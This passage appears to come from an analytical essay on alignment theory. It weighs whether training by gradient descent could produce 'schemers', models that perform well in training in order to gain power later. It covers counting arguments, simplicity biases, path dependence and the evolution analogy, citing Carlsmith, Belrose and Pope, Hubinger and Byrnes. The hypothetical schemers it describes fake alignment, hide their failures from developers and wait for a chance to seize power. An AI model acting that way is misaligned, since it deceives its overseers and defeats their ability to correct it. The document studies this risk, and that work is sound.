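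The step size also limited how far GRPO could move the weights. AdamW seldom moves a weight by much more than the step size in one update, so even if each weight had kept moving in the same direction, the total distance for one task would have been only about 25. The distance on Countdown was 1.00, so most steps must have been smaller than the step size allowed or have cancelled out. But the exact ratio of 87 to 1 depends on the settings of both methods. GRPO's movement levelled off within about 50 steps, but this is weak evidence that it had reached a natural stopping point, because the falling step size would have slowed it anyway.

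ES is not a close model of an evolving population either. Its 30 copies never reproduce or compete over several generations, and each update combines all of their perturbations into one set of weights. No variant can therefore spread through the copies to fixation.

In ES, a larger population averages over more perturbations, so the weights move randomly at a slower rate. By contrast, the rate of neutral substitution in a biological population does not depend on the population's size.

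## What the comparison means for arguments about the goals of AI systems

Some of the best-known arguments about AI risk concern solutions with equal training loss. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that values gold coins will do well, and so will one that values something else but collects coins because it expects to benefit later. If both give the same outputs on every training example, their loss is equal, and chance and the biases of the training process determine which one training produces.

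Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Models that value what the developers rewarded, something that closely tracks it, or the reward itself could score equally well. These three kinds of model need fairly specific goals, but a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as good performance in training helps to achieve the goal and the goal extends beyond the period that training rewards. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if they produced a goal-directed model that was somewhat better than humans and understood its own situation.

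The worry is about networks that behave the same way on the training data but differently elsewhere, for instance when one of them has a real opportunity to seize power.

### Three selection rules and their answers

Suppose that 1,001 goals would lead to identical behaviour in training and that the developers intended only one of them. If training were equally likely to produce each goal, the chance of getting the intended one would be about 0.1%.

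If training instead picks in proportion to volume in weight space, what matters is how much of the network each goal uses up. Let the network be a memory of 100 bits, and let a goal fix k of them and leave the rest free. The number of settings that contain the goal is then

2^(100 − k).

A goal that needs 20 bits has about a million times as many settings as one that needs 40. A third possibility is that the optimizer has a preference of its own and always reaches, say, the goal that takes the least computation to act on. The intended goal's chances are then as follows:

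| Training selects by | Intended goal needs 20 bits, the others 40 | Intended goal needs 40 bits, the others 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Volume | 99.9% | about 1 in a billion |
| Least computation | 100% if the intended goal takes the least, otherwise 0% | the same |

Counting the goals more carefully would not show which row applies. The volume experiments with small networks are evidence against the first row and suggest a mixture of the other two, but nobody has done such experiments on goals.

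### Reasoning from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by methods like today's would have preferences very different from human ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by their critics, describes their support for this thesis as an analogy to evolution. In the usual version of the analogy, natural selection favoured people who left more offspring, but it produced people who want sex and rich food rather than people who mainly want offspring. Satisfying those desires used to go along with having offspring, but people now use contraception and eat snacks. As long as the two kinds of desire led to the same behaviour, selection could not favour one over the other.

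The most defensible version of this argument is only that strong selection for a result does not guarantee a mind that wants that result, and one example is enough to prove this. Much of the debate has taken place on internet forums, where defenders of the analogy add that the details of gradient descent are irrelevant because both processes select for what a system does rather than why it does it.

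Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human evolution is a different kind of case from AI training. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities.) Evolution shaped a brain that then learns from scratch in each lifetime. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution takes one step. People today also learned in a different world from their distant ancestors, so comparing the two groups means comparing two training runs on different data. The worry about AI is instead that one trained system will behave differently in a new situation. Pope concludes that human behaviour is no evidence about how far an AI's behaviour will change after training.

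This is a strong objection to using evolution to estimate how likely or how severe the problem is. The modest claim still holds, but we hardly need evolution to support it. The networks that learned the wrong rule of English grammar from examples that fitted both rules are more direct evidence, because they were trained by gradient descent.

Pope also thinks current models get their values much more from their training data than from their architecture or optimizer. He expects, for example, that replacing Adam with Lion, a newer optimizer, would have little effect on how nice a language model is, but he reports no experiment that tests this. In example A, changing the optimizer changes the model's output only for inputs whose answers the training data don't determine, and a second, independent training example would remove the difference. His prediction is therefore plausible for situations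 that the training data cover well, but less certain for the unusual situations that the argument about schemers concerns.

### Whether the differences in bias matter

Forum participants have also compared the biases of the two processes in detail. One listed sex, genetic hitchhiking and junk DNA (DNA with no known use to the organism) as unique to evolution, and continuous weights and the ability to adjust them all at once as unique to SGD. The participant thought that none of these differences affected the basic analogy. That is right for the modest claim, but anyone predicting which goal training will select has to take the differences into account.

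Random mutations would eventually scramble an unused mechanism in a genome, as they do with junk DNA. In a neural network, a mechanism that never affected behaviour during training would stay intact under plain SGD but fade under weight decay.

Another participant argued that evolution and deep learning favour different kinds of simplicity, with evolution favouring short instructions and deep learning favouring short computations. A small mutation can set off a chain of millions of steps in a cell or a brain, and it can persist if those steps use little energy. A network has to produce its output in a limited number of layers. On this view, long chains of planning towards a distant goal would come more easily to evolved minds than to trained networks. However, the limit on layers applies to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can use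 many passes, although people can then read at least part of the plan.

A third participant asked whether the analogy would be less apt if the optimizer mattered less than the map from parameters to functions. In one respect it would be more apt, because evolution has a similar map from genotypes to phenotypes, which also favours simple results. But we can't infer from evolution's bias towards symmetric shapes which goals a transformer can easily represent.

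### Whether the number of goals is evidence

A counting argument is the claim that schemers are likely because so many goals lead to scheming. Carlsmith separates a strict version from a hazy one. The strict version is that SGD will probably select a schemer because possible schemers are more numerous. He doubts this inference, and compares it to predicting that a man called Bob will eat Chinese food because his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, when Bob may prefer Mexican. The hazy version, which Carlsmith finds more persuasive but admits is informal, is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids it.

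Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. They argue that the same reasoning would predict that networks memorize their training data and fail on everything else. Their example is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. With 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training problems perfectly. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem, yet the trained network generalized to new ones. Belrose and Pope attribute the mistake in counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possibilities when there is no known reason to favour any of them. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

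Evan Hubinger, a researcher who has long argued that scheming is a serious possibility, replied that the parallel argument wrongly counts functions instead of the programs or weight settings that produce them. A program that stores a table of answers uses up most of its memory, while a short program for addition leaves most of the memory free, and every way of filling the free part gives another program for addition. By this count, simple functions are more common than complex ones, so networks should generalize. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes likewise calls counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. This corresponds to the second row of the table above.

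The reply preserves counting as a method, but it makes the conclusion much harder to reach. Counting goals only requires observing that many of them would lead to scheming, whereas counting weight settings requires knowing how much of a network each goal would occupy. Critics answered that nobody knows enough about networks to work that out.

The parallel argument also has a gap. Success on held-out problems is good evidence that SGD avoids memorizing networks, but not that it avoids schemers. A schemer would also solve those problems, because it has learned the task and has a motive to do it well.

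Belrose and Pope also argue that a goal is only a convenient summary of behaviour, and that a network has no separate place where a goal sits and could be swapped for another. They mention the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where most such dots are flies, the frog catches the same number of flies with either aim, and in their view there is no further fact about which aim it really has. Evolution and SGD need only produce the right behaviour in the situations that a system is likely to meet. This is a good reason not to treat goals as separate items on a list from which training chooses. But a frog that moved to a place full of black pebbles would either snap at them or leave them alone. Even if goals are patterns of behaviour, we still need to know which behaviour training selects for situations unlike the training data, and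 the data may allow several answers.

The dispute continued in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), which uses a puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if the line joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. A "random line" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw it, and the post argues that the same is true of a "random goal".

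One commenter replied that the choice of procedure hardly matters, because under almost any probability distribution over the weights of a very large network, only a tiny share of the superintelligent networks would have friendly goals, unless someone built specific information about friendliness into the distribution. The post's author answered that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs in most such animals because they are useful. The author still accepted that counting provides some evidence, but said this evidence is weaker the less the procedure resembles real training. This position seems reasonable, though it leaves open whether training favours friendly goals as strongly as life on land favours legs, and the author says that nobody knows.

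### Which goal is simplest

If training favors simpler models among those that perform equally well, schemers appear to have an advantage, because almost any long-term goal would motivate good performance and training could select a very simple one. Carlsmith doubts that this advantage is large. A capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward to do its work, whether or not it is a schemer, so a simpler goal would simplify only the part that directs the model's motivation towards one concept instead of another.

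Schemers must also do extra reasoning to work out that good performance serves their goals and to watch for chances to act on those goals. Whether this makes them less simple depends on how simplicity is defined. Hubinger measures it by the length of the program needed to describe what the network does, and a short program can take a long time to run. Carlsmith often uses the number of weights that the network devotes to the task. He guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. Byrnes agrees that a bias towards fast computation would count against deception, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but he thinks the effect could be extremely small.

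Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Experiments support the general tendency, but language models also learn to make abrupt changes when ordinary tasks require them, such as responding completely differently when "not" is inserted into an instruction. The tendency is therefore weak evidence against scheming until someone measures how strong it is for behaviour of this kind.

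If extra reasoning lowers performance, the solutions are no longer tied, and the gradient itself favours non-schemers. Carlsmith illustrates how strong this effect could be by supposing that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step rules out half of the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and large training runs have far more steps. But the loss can rule out a goal only if the goal leads to different outputs on some training example. If schemers and non-schemers give identical outputs throughout training, the loss cannot distinguish them after any number of steps, and only an implicit bias can favour one over the other.

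### Whether the path matters

Hubinger and Hebbar use the term path dependence for how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of training. One can predict the result by comparing finished models if path dependence is low, but has to consider what training would build first if it is high. Evolution is the usual example of a path-dependent process. Animals with wheels are practically unknown, perhaps because no series of useful intermediate forms leads to a wheel, although wheels may also work poorly in most natural environments.

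Carlsmith objects that the term combines several questions, which may have different answers. One is whether a different seed would lead to an importantly different model. Another is whether a slight change in the training procedure would. A third is whether it matters that SGD has to build a model step by step.

The small examples support this objection. Guess and check gives a different network with each seed, even though it doesn't build the network step by step. In the squared version of example A, the order in which the weights grow determines the outcome, yet every run that starts with both weights equal and tiny ends near the same sparse solution. We therefore can't tell whether the order of learning matters in language models from whether different seeds give different results.

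Carlsmith guesses that the path training takes matters, and he thinks this makes scheming more likely. In his view, a direct comparison of finished models favours non-schemers, because schemers have to do extra reasoning. The most likely way to get a schemer is therefore for training to produce a suitable goal early on. Once the model performs well for the sake of that goal, there is little pressure in training to replace it. Some researchers disagree that the path matters, because they think SGD can usually find a path to whatever it favours in a space with so many dimensions. Carlsmith points out that evolution presumably also works in a space with many dimensions.

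Katja Grace, another AI researcher, has raised a problem for this account, and Carlsmith takes it seriously. Once a model schemes, the content of its goal has no effect on its training behaviour, because a schemer that wants paperclips produces the same outputs as one that wants staples. The model's goal might then "float around", changing from one goal that leads to scheming to another. If so, the model could not protect its goal by performing well, which would remove one of the main reasons to scheme.

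A goal that training neither favours nor penalises resembles a neutral allele, but SGD would not necessarily change it the way genetic drift changes an allele. Drift would keep replacing the goal at random, and evolution strategies would also move the weights at random. Plain SGD could leave the goal exactly as it was, because no training example would produce a gradient that changed it. Weight decay would push the network towards whichever goal it can store with the smallest weights. It would not leave the network without a goal, because a model with no goal that led it to perform well would have a higher loss, and the gradient would correct this. In practice, the weights that store the goal probably serve other purposes too, so continued training would alter them for reasons unrelated to the goal. Whether the goal survived would then depend on how the network stored it, which the theory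 of small networks cannot predict.

### Two tempting inferences

SGD's implicit bias is a reason to expect safe outcomes only if, among the goals that fit the training data, it favours the intended one. As example A showed, a bias towards small weights can lead away from the right answer. A strong bias towards the wrong goal would be worse than chance in one respect, because every run would end up with that goal. Byrnes adds that the simplest goal would almost certainly be a bad one.

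The best support for the missing premise is practical experience. Belrose and Pope say that deep learning would have no economic value if networks did not usually generalize as people want. One forum critic replied that developers have learned to anticipate how networks generalize and change the data when they dislike the result. The success of deep learning therefore reflects the developers' corrections as well as the networks' biases. Developers can make these corrections only when they can see the failure, and a schemer would try to hide it.

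Equal training loss does not justify the opposite inference, that the outcome is arbitrary because the data do not determine the goal. If "arbitrary" means that the goal varies from run to run, the biases must also be weak compared with chance. If it means that the goal has no connection with what the developers wanted, the biases must also favour goals regardless of human intentions.

Langosco and colleagues (2023), whose experiment a commenter on the essay cites, trained a network to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned a wrong but simple rule, to go right instead of going to the coin, even though a vast number of stranger rules also fitted the data. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to correct the behaviour.

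Byrnes doubts that this result carries over to more capable systems. The game-playing network could not have schemed, but a model that could scheme would collect the coin wherever the developers put it, so the extra levels would not reveal whether it had the intended goal. Training ten such models with different seeds would not reveal this either. If all ten behaved well on every test, they might share the intended goal, share a different one, or have ten different goals that are all served by behaving well for now.
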